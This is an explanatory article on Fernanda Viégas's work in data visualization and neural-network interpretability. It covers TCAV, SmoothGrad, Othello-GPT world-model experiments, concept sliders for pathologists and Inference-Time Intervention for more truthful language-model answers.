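# Fernanda Viégas on visualizing neural networks, truthfulness and chatbots' models of their users

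## Who is Fernanda Viégas, and how did visualization lead her to neural networks?

Fernanda Viégas (born 1971) is a Brazilian computer scientist and designer, a professor of computer science at Harvard and a principal scientist at Google. She first became known for data visualization, the craft of turning data into pictures that people can explore. Her later work is mostly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. These are the programs behind image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots. They learn from examples instead of following written rules, so even their developers cannot look up why they produced a given answer. She has done nearly all of this research with the mathematician Martin Wattenberg, and students or Google colleagues led many of the papers.

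### From graphic design to Google and Harvard

Viégas studied graphic design and art history at the University of Kansas and then moved to the MIT Media Lab, where she finished a doctorate in 2005 under Judith Donath. Her early systems visualized online conversation. In one, Chat Circles, people in a chat room could follow only the conversations near them on the screen.

She and Wattenberg began working together in 2003. According to Edge's *Fernanda B. Viegas*, she joined IBM's Visual Communication Lab in October 2005. Their History Flow drew the whole editing history of a Wikipedia article as bands of color, one color per author, so that a vandal's deletion and its repair showed up as a short break in the bands. It led to some of the earliest research on how Wikipedia's editors repair vandalism. Many Eyes followed in 2007. She recalls in MIT Media Lab's *Fernanda B. Viegas* that it was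 the first system that let non-experts upload data and make advanced interactive visualizations online without writing code. In 2010 the two left IBM to found a studio, Flowing Media, and Google acquired it three months later.

They also kept making art. Their Wind Map (2012) draws live wind speeds over the United States as moving trails. Professional meteorologists started using it, and one who had looked at such data daily for 25 years told the pair that the map had helped him better understand some differences in wind patterns. Viégas tells that story in *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, a notice from Harvard's engineering school, and adds, "That's what I want to do."

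At Google she and Wattenberg founded People + AI Research, or PAIR, a team that studies how people use and understand machine learning. According to the Harvard notice from November 2020, they co-led the team and planned to give up day-to-day management but keep advising on strategy. She was due at Harvard in spring 2022. She has probably stopped co-leading PAIR. Her current profile, Berkman Klein Center's *Fernanda Viégas*, lists her as a co-founder but not as a leader, though older biographies that call her a co-lead are still online. At Harvard she and Wattenberg run the Insight + Interaction Lab. According to Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas*, she now aims to use advances in interpretability, "usually aimed at experts," to give lay users more control of AI systems.

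### Activations, directions, probes and interventions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the inside of a network has a geometry that people can try to draw. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the idea.

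A layer of an image classifier with two activations might produce (2, 1) for a photograph of a horse. If, across many photographs, the activations shift along (0.6, 0.8) as the animal gets stripier, that vector is a direction, meaning a line through activation space along which some property varies. A picture's stripiness score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The horse scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a picture with activations (1, 3) scores 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0. A rule that labels everything above 2.5 "striped" is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Researchers normally find the weights and the cutoff by training on labeled examples. This probe is linear because it uses a weighted sum. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own and can pick up patterns that no single direction captures.

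A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activations while the network runs and checking whether the output changes. For example, adding two units of the stripe direction to the horse changes its activations to (3.2, 2.6). Suppose the remaining layers compute a "zebra" score as three times the second activation minus the first. The score rises from 1 to 4.6, so stripes affect it. Now suppose they compute a "car" score as four times the first activation minus three times the second. That score stays at 5, so stripes have no effect on it, even though the probe reads them equally well in both cases. Later experiments on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, depend on this distinction.

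### Tools for seeing networks and data

Several of the tools that Viégas and her colleagues built show a neural network as it learns. TensorFlow Playground puts a tiny network on a web page, where visitors can add neurons and watch the boundary between two groups of colored dots bend during training. GAN Lab does something similar for a pair of networks, one producing fake data and the other learning to tell it from real data. Their software library deeplearn.js made it practical to train networks in a browser, and it grew into TensorFlow.js. "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" (2016) is an interactive article about t-SNE, a method that maps points from a high-dimensional space onto a flat page while trying to keep neighbors together. Readers can change the settings and see that the size of a cluster, or the gap between two clusters, may mean nothing, and that pure noise can look like structure.

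Another tool, the Graph Visualizer, draws a network's operations as a diagram that developers can collapse and expand. The Embedding Projector, which Labocine credits to Daniel Smilkov, Viégas, Wattenberg and their Google group, lets anyone explore high-dimensional data in a browser and see where a network places items. The Harvard lab later built AttentionViz, which maps attention, the step in which a transformer (the design behind modern language models) determines which parts of its input are relevant to which others.

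A model's failures often start with its data. Facets displays a dataset so that people can spot gaps and imbalances before training a model on it. The What-If Tool lets a user change one detail of an example, such as a loan applicant's income, and see whether the prediction changes. PAIR's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) allows similar tests on text. PAIR also wrote the People + AI Guidebook for product designers and AI Explorables, a series of interactive essays for general readers.

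### From pixels to concepts

With an image classifier, the obvious thing to ask is which parts of the picture produced the label. A common answer is a sensitivity map. It takes the network's score S for a class, such as "gazelle," and computes how much that score would change if each pixel of the image x changed slightly: M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x. The maps tend to come out speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, a paper Viégas co-wrote, suspected that the gradient itself was jumpy. When they altered an image too slightly for a human to notice, the derivatives at a single pixel swung widely although the network still classified the image correctly. Their remedy is to average. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and takes the mean:

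M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the best balance, and using more than 50 copies changed little. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged by eye because there is no correct map to compare with, and a coherent map may still be wrong.

Pixels are also an awkward unit for most questions people have. A zoologist wants to know whether stripes matter to "zebra," and no single pixel is a stripe. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced with Viégas among the authors, answers in terms of concepts that the user chooses. It goes like this:

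1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a batch of random pictures. Thirty per concept were enough in one of the tests.
2. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept vector v.
3. For each zebra photograph, the method computes a directional derivative: the rate at which the zebra score h rises as the activations f(x) move along v. In symbols this is ∇h(f(x)) · v. In the toy network above it is (−1, 3) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.8, which matches the rise of 3.6 over two units.
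4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which that derivative is positive. If it is positive for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8.

The score counts only the sign of each influence, so a faint influence weighs as much as a strong one. Another problem is that any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

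In two widely used image networks, stripes influenced predictions of "zebra" and red influenced predictions of "fire engine," as expected. The concept "female" influenced predictions of "apron," although nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender. The team also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate, and TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of the higher grade was influencing its level 1 predictions. The doctor they consulted could describe the error in her own terms and wanted to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but she had no way to do so.

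To compare TCAV with pixel maps, Kim and colleagues needed a case in which they knew what a network relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions then showed roughly whether each one relied on the picture or the words. TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched the results of that test. Fifty online workers looked at maps from SmoothGrad and one other method, and correctly picked whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people read those any better. The result still counts against pixel maps, and three of the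 five people who wrote the SmoothGrad paper, including Viégas, co-wrote the paper that reported it.

### Maps of language, and a warning about them

The same geometric approach works on text. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), another paper that Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote, described one network that translated between many languages. On maps of its internal vectors, sentences with the same meaning tended to be close together whatever their language, a hint that the network had formed a partly shared representation across languages.

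Three years later, Coenen, Reif and colleagues, again including the pair, studied BERT in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). BERT is a transformer from Google that produces a vector for each word in its context. They built a tool that takes a word, fetches 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it, and maps the word's 1,000 vectors. The vectors for "die" formed three distinct clusters, one for each meaning. Within one cluster, the sentences were roughly ordered by how many people had died.

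To measure what the picture showed, they tried a very crude classifier. It averages the vectors for each known sense of a word and assigns a new occurrence to the nearest average. It scored 71.1 on a standard test of telling word senses apart, against 70.1 for the best earlier result in their comparison and 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense. They also looked for grammar in BERT's attention values. A linear probe using these values classified whether two words stood in a direct grammatical relation with 85.8 percent accuracy (chance was 50), and a second one identified the type of relation, out of 30, with 71.9 percent accuracy.

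John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had earlier found that, after a suitable linear transformation, the *squared* distance between two words' vectors in BERT roughly equals the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Coenen and colleagues gave a reason why the square might be natural. If every branch of a tree is a step of length one, at right angles to all the others, then two words m branches apart are √m apart in space, by Pythagoras, and squaring that distance gives m. Any tree can be laid out this way in a space with enough dimensions, but generally no layout makes the unsquared distances equal the number of steps.

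They proposed that position can represent both grammar and meaning because the two occupy separate subspaces. They found that sense information survived when they compressed the 768 dimensions to 128, but this evidence is suggestive at most, because their trained compression scored 71.2 percent and a random one of the same size scored 69.6 percent.

Two years later, much of the same group published a warning about this style of work, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to learn what single neurons in BERT represent, and used the common method of running many sentences through the network and reading those that activate a neuron most. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to represent something different in each dataset, though the network was the same. Among questions from the website Quora, its top sentences were about the meaning of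 songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

To see how common this was, the team collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten. The annotators didn't know which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and in 14 percent of the random sets. So the patterns were real, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. And when the team replaced neurons with randomly chosen directions, which nobody would expect to stand for anything, both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets.

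This happens partly because each dataset fills its own region of BERT's space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different part of the space each time. BERT also places similar sentences near one another, so the top ten will have something in common in any dataset. Some directions have a consistent meaning across datasets, while others have a meaning only within one. The practical advice is to test any interpretation on several datasets, including interpretations of concept vectors, since people choose the examples that define those vectors.

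Interventions test what a direction does, not just what it resembles, but Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some methods for intervening on part of a network's activations can also produce illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the critics had defined "illusion" so broadly that it included good explanations, and that the cases found in practice came from how the critics had trained and evaluated the method. They granted that the criticism had moved the field forward.

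### Concept sliders for pathologists

The doctor in the TCAV study could see which concept was misleading the model but could not reduce its influence. A Google team that included Viégas gave pathologists roughly that ability in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019). Pathologists diagnose cancer from tissue under a microscope and often look up similar past cases when unsure. A neural network can find such cases by turning each image into a vector and returning its nearest neighbors. But which similarities matter depends on the case. A pathologist may care about the shape of one gland while the search keeps matching the tissue around it.

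Their prototype, SMILY, let users redirect a search in three ways. They could crop the image to the region that mattered, pick good results and ask for more like them, or move sliders for medical concepts such as "fused glands." Each slider used a concept vector of the kind used in TCAV. If q is the vector for the query image and v is the concept vector, moving the slider to +0.5 starts the search from q + 0.5v, without changing the network. With q = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the search starts from (2.3, 1.4) and returns the images nearest to that point. Concept vectors learned from only 20 labeled images were close to those learned from the full set.

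The sliders made the chosen concept more prominent in the search results. Pathologists who did not know which results were which rated its presence at 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without. In the main study, twelve pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which earlier experts had disagreed. They used SMILY for three of the images and a conventional list of search results for the other three.

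| Average rating, 1 to 7 | SMILY | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Benevolence of the system | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Would keep using it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All twelve preferred SMILY, but neither diagnostic accuracy nor the doctors' confidence differed significantly between the two systems. With twelve people and six images, the study was too small to detect a small difference, and Cai and colleagues note that finding one would take a full clinical trial. The study does show that the doctors trusted SMILY more and found its results more useful, but not whether that greater trust was justified.

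How the pathologists used the controls is perhaps more revealing than the ratings. When a search returned something odd, they used the tools to find out whether the algorithm had made a mistake or detected something they had missed. Without having been given an explanation of the network, they ran small experiments on it, such as cropping out a suspicious gland and searching again to see whether the odd results went away.

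Giving users control over the search also caused problems. At its maximum, the "fused glands" slider sometimes returned images of harmless connective tissue with small dots that looked like very fused glands, so the concept vector had picked up a coincidental resemblance as well as the concept. One pathologist worried about steering the search toward the answer they already had in mind. Cai and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias, and suggest that a system could point out refinements the user has not tried, or flag when new evidence favors a different diagnosis. Both problems are relevant to TalkTuner, the later dashboard that lets people adjust what a chatbot has inferred about them.

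## Do neural networks build internal models of the world?

Researchers disagree about what a language model learns from predicting the next word. Some think it stores surface statistics, a long list of correlations between words. Others think it forms a world model, an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the text. The answer matters for Viégas's later proposal of a dashboard that displays what a chatbot has inferred, because such a dashboard requires the chatbot to have internal states that can be read.

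Internal world models are hard to study in networks trained on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a sentence. A board game is easier because its state is the position on the board, which a short program can compute from the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore trained a network on Othello for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Kenneth Li led the work, and Viégas and Wattenberg were co-authors.

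### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc's current color therefore depends on the moves made since it was placed.

The network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per layer. It received games only as lists of squares, such as C5, and had to predict the next square. The input didn't indicate that there was a board, that discs had colors, or that C4 lay next to C5. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

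On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the team removed every game that starts with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which cut a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the rest made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time on games it had never seen.

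To test whether the network represented the board internally, the team then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20 percent, compared with 27 to 29 percent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with 26 percent on the untrained network.

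### Editing a single disc

The team tested whether the network uses this internal board by changing it and checking the network's predictions. A change to one disc illustrates the method. In these games black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps D5 against E5 and turns it black. White now has one disc, on E4, and three legal moves: C4 (trapping D4), E6 (trapping E5) and C6 (trapping D5 on the diagonal).

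Suppose an experimenter edits the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white and every other square as before. C6 is then illegal, because no black disc lies between it and E4, but B5 (trapping C5), D3 (trapping D4) and F5 (trapping E5) become legal. If the network computes its predictions from the internal board, they should change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, although the input is still "C5." No real game can produce this position, since playing C5 always flips D5.

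Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent, adjusting the activations for the latest move until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. Editing one layer was not enough. In one case the next layer restored the original disc, and the change lasted only when they repeated the edit in later layers. They ran 1,000 tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards that it cannot, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. The result on unreachable boards is especially hard to explain by memorization, because no training game contains such a position.

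The same edits produced a new kind of picture, the latent saliency map, which colors each square by how much the probability of a predicted move falls when the experimenter changes the network's representation of that square. It extends the idea behind TCAV from concepts in photographs to discs on a board. The maps for the synthetic version mostly highlighted the discs that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered for the championship version, as expected of a network that imitates experts.

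### Mine and yours

The 2022 paper wrongly concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way." In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the error to the labels. When they labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, a linear probe was up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for a linear probe for black and white.

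A linear probe can fail to distinguish black discs from white ones even when the network represents "mine" versus "yours" along a single direction. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours," and let p be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × p = 1, and no weighted sum of m and p equals their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the original nonlinear probe worked.

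Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" vector at every layer flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" vector erased one with 0.02. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white seem like the natural categories to a person watching the board, but a network that predicts both players' moves can apply one set of rules to both if it tracks which discs belong to the player about to move.

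To test whether the result depended on one small network, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025). When trained on all the synthetic data, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. The activations of different models also matched closely after a linear transformation, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence for a world model than probing. This evidence may be weaker than they suggest, because they compared the last hidden layer, where networks that make nearly identical predictions could resemble each other whether or not they track a board. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to 3–6 percent on synthetic games and 22–37 percent on championship games.

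Another worry about probes is that part of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of it one can predict from who placed each disc, if no disc ever flips. The answer is 80 percent. That is the floor, and the ceiling is 100 percent because the full list of moves determines the board. Garg then computes the share of the gap that a probe covers:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

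The linear black-and-white probe has an accuracy of 0.74, below its floor of 0.80. Its share of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine-and-yours probe, at 0.99, covers 92 percent of the gap above its floor of 0.81. Garg found that a nonlinear black-and-white probe covers only 45 percent, though the accuracy reported in 2022 would put it a little above 90. The linear mine-and-yours result is therefore firmer, and it requires the network to represent the effect of flips.

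### What counts as a world model

Part of the dispute is about what "world model" means. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that experimenters can test. Its main example is the "sentiment neuron." In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The table compares the sentiment neuron with Othello-GPT.

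| Symbol | Meaning | Sentiment neuron | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The world | Reviewers and their feelings | A game in progress |
| α | How the world becomes data | Writing and collecting reviews | Listing the moves |
| f₁ | The network up to its activations | Calculations up to the neuron | Layers before the probe |
| g | A simple readout of the activations | Picking out one neuron | The linear mine-and-yours probe |
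| M | The world model | The writer's sentiment | The state of all 64 squares |
| φ₁ | A simple description of the world | A person judging the sentiment | Looking at the board |

The network contains a world model if φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, at least approximately, where ∘ means that the function on the right is applied first. The two sides of the equation are two routes from the world to M. A person can look at the world and describe it (φ₁), or record it as data (α), run the first part of the network on the data (f₁) and read the activations (g). Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, because a complicated enough readout could itself compute what the network is supposed to have computed.

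Some trivial cases would still pass, so the definition adds conditions to exclude them. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. For example, statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding geography inside a language model does not prove that the network learned it. Othello-GPT does well on this condition, since its activations reveal far more of the board than Garg's simple summary of the moves does.

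The model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could compute it from the output either. A network has to represent sentiment if it is trained to rate sentiment, but not if it is trained to predict characters. Othello-GPT outputs probabilities for the next move, and many different boards allow the same moves, so the output does not determine the board.

A *causal* world model also affects what the network does. In symbols, h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where f₂ is the rest of the network, h extracts some aspect of its output, and φ₂ predicts that aspect from M. The network wrote negative text when Radford's team fixed the sentiment neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron was therefore causal, but it did not fully explain the output because it did not determine each next character. The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT also meets this condition, although the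 definition cuts the network at a single layer and the best edits changed several. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg answer that editing one layer also had some effect, but a weaker one, because unedited activations for earlier moves carried the old board forward.

Finally, a *local* world model works only for some inputs. A general chatbot might track the state of a small scene a user describes but have no such model for other topics. For general-purpose systems, the three speculate that a local model "is the most we can hope to find." The definition also covers only representations of the current state, and leaves out whether a network can simulate the results of an action.

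In a 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg call the world model hypothesis controversial and argue that partial models are enough for interface design.

### Heuristics and incoherent maps

Emily Bender and other skeptics had argued that learning by predicting sequences is inherently limited, and that a system relying on surface correlations may fail on unfamiliar data. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that such training can yield *only* surface statistics. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because a list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, while a text leaves most of the world it describes unspecified.

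A second objection is that the network may sometimes use shortcuts that do not need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues expected the correct board to appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the middle of the game onward, the moves sometimes came first. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues described Othello-GPT as "a bag of heuristics." One neuron, for instance, roughly followed this rule: if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such neurons. In layer 5, short decision trees accounted for most of the variation in the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered the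 model's probability for a move about twice as much when that pattern made the move legal as when another pattern did.

The two readings overlap, because Lin's example is itself a rule for updating the internal board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede that Othello-GPT uses "brittle heuristics" alongside its world model. They write that when their conditions hold only approximately, the evidence supports "a world model that only partially explains the system's behavior."

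Behavioral tests provide stronger evidence against world models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a network's outputs are consistent with one coherent world. For example, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should allow the same continuations. A model that gave good taxi directions failed such a test and coped badly with detours. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts that the championship version of Othello-GPT failed too. It accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board, and it produced mostly invalid games when the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones.

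The synthetic version passed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model recovers the structure of its world only as far as the data require. These results fit that conclusion, though the synthetic set was also more than a hundred times larger. Cao and colleagues found that even the synthetic version gives some probability to illegal moves, and that the total grows during a game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58.

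The two sides are partly measuring different things. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would deny that it contains a world model. A probe can also find a representation of the board inside a network that behaves incoherently. Anyone who wants to rely on an internal state therefore needs to test both the network's behavior and its internals.

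### Depth inside an image generator

In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for a world model in Stable Diffusion, an image generator used by millions of people. The generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps, 15 in this study, until a picture appears. Its training included no explicit information about depth, yet its pictures usually look like coherent three-dimensional scenes.

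The team generated 1,000 images and kept the 617 suitable ones. An invented scene has no true depth to measure, so they used two other networks to label each finished image, one marking the main object and one estimating depth. Linear probes then predicted these labels from the generator's activations. The team scored the main-object predictions by overlap, calculated as twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The probes scored 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 on a generator with random weights. Their depth error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best on the random-weight generator.

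This information appeared early. The activations contained an outline of the main object by the second step, when a person would see almost nothing but noise. In one example they contained the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while the depth-estimating network could not recover it from the unfinished picture until step 11. Probes on a separate component that processes the same compressed picture found little at step 5 (an overlap of 0.15 for the main object). The generator therefore seems to have computed this information instead of passing on something already obvious in its input.

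To test whether the activations had a causal role, the team kept the prompt and starting noise the same, shifted the main object's outline, and adjusted the activations until the probe read the new position. The median overlap between the requested outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. Shifting the depth map in the same way cut the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. In one sequence, they moved a motorbike across the scene. The edits changed the pictures but did not give exact control over where an object appeared.

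### From separate directions to structure

The linear Othello probes describe the board with 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. This list doesn't show that D4 and D5 are neighbors, or that discs labeled "mine" on both squares belong to the same player. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) surveyed how networks might combine vectors to represent relations and called for more research. Addition alone is not enough, because if a network represented "the dog bit the man" by adding one vector per word, "the man bit the dog" would have the same sum.

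One possible answer is the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed for this purpose in 1990. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried it on Othello-GPT. Each square s has a vector r, and each state of a square ("mine," "yours" or "empty") has a vector f. Multiplying every number in r by every number in f gives a matrix, r fᵀ, that binds the two together. The matrices for all squares add up to one matrix for the board:

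B = Σ r_s f_sᵀ

Suppose a board has only two squares, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the vector for "mine" is (1, 0) and the vector for "yours" is (0, 1). With "mine" on the first square and "yours" on the second, B has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the discs gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two boards remain distinct, whereas adding the four vectors would give (2, 2) for both. The probe checks whether the first square is "mine" by computing r₁ᵀ B f_mine, which is 1 for the original board and 0 after the swap.

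In the real probe, training finds these vectors along with a linear map from the activations to B. The probe read the board with 99 percent accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85 percent, so ordinary compression alone doesn't explain the saving. Swapping states in B brought move errors close to zero, even with several squares changed at once.

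The arrangement of the square vectors also resembled the board. About 60 percent of the vectors nearest to a square's own belonged to its neighboring squares on the board. The distances between squares in rows and columns explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 percent for a control probe trained on artificial activations and 3 percent for one trained on random boards.

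A direction that researchers find with a linear probe may therefore be one aspect of a richer structure. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or stores squares and colors separately. Their method also requires researchers to know in advance which parts to look for. They can get these from the rules of Othello, but nobody has a complete list of what a chatbot might represent about a person.

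## Can a model's internal signals make its answers more truthful?

Editing one disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. If a language model represents whether a statement is true, a similar edit might make its answers more accurate. Li, Patel and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, tried this on LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that scholars once thought the Earth was flat.

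Probes on LLaMA's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's own accuracy in answering the questions. The team took this as a sign that the model in some sense "knows" more than it tells. But the two accuracies come from different tasks. A probe judges a finished answer, so it would be right about half the time by guessing, while a model that has to write its own answer doesn't start from that 50% baseline.

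### Shifting a few attention heads

Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI, changes the activations of a transformer's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head collects information from earlier words and adds the result to what the layer passes on. The method has five steps:

1. Join each question to its listed true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and record every head's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word).
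2. Train one linear probe per head to separate true pairs from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right for 83.3 percent of pairs it had not seen.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. The team settled on K = 48.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction θ (scaled to length one) from the mean activations for false answers to the mean for true answers. Also compute σ, the standard deviation of the activations along θ.
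5. While the model writes, add ασθ to the head's activations at every token. The number α sets the strength and is the same for all heads. The team chose 15.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head has only two activations, which average (1.0, 2.0) for false answers and (1.4, 2.3) for true ones. The difference is (0.4, 0.3), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives the direction θ = (0.8, 0.6). If the standard deviation σ along θ is 0.5 and the multiplier α is 15, the shift is ασθ = 7.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6.0, 4.5), which moves (1.0, 2.0) to (7.0, 6.5). That is far beyond the average for true answers, because a shift of 15 standard deviations is always much larger than the ordinary variation along the direction.

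The shift doesn't depend on the question, so developers can store it in the model's weights, and it adds almost no computation.

### The 2023 results

The main score on TruthfulQA is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 graded the answers. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions.

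| Percent | Combined score | Combined score with ITI | Truthful | Truthful with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 | 31.6 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | 32.7 | 66.6 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 | 55.6 | 88.6 |

Alpaca's rise from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, which the paper's abstract calls a gain in "truthfulness," is a rise in its combined score. Few-shot prompting, which puts sample questions and answers in the prompt, raised LLaMA's score more than ITI did, and adding ITI to it gained only two more points.

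The direction of the shift mattered. In a separate comparison on LLaMA, shifting in random directions raised the combined score only from 30.5 to 31.2 percent, while shifting along the direction between the two means raised it to 42.3 percent. Using the probe's own weights as the direction gave 34.8 percent, so the direction a probe uses to classify answers is not necessarily the best one for changing them.

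Increasing the strength α made the answers more truthful but also produced more replies of "I have no comment," so the combined score rose and then fell. For Vicuna, dividing the combined score by the truthful share shows that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent.

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to three other benchmarks without retuning. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA, and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. They suggested that training on text gives a model "a world model of real-world truths," but they did not claim that ITI was close to sufficient to ensure truthful answers, or that they understood what it did to the model's internal representations.

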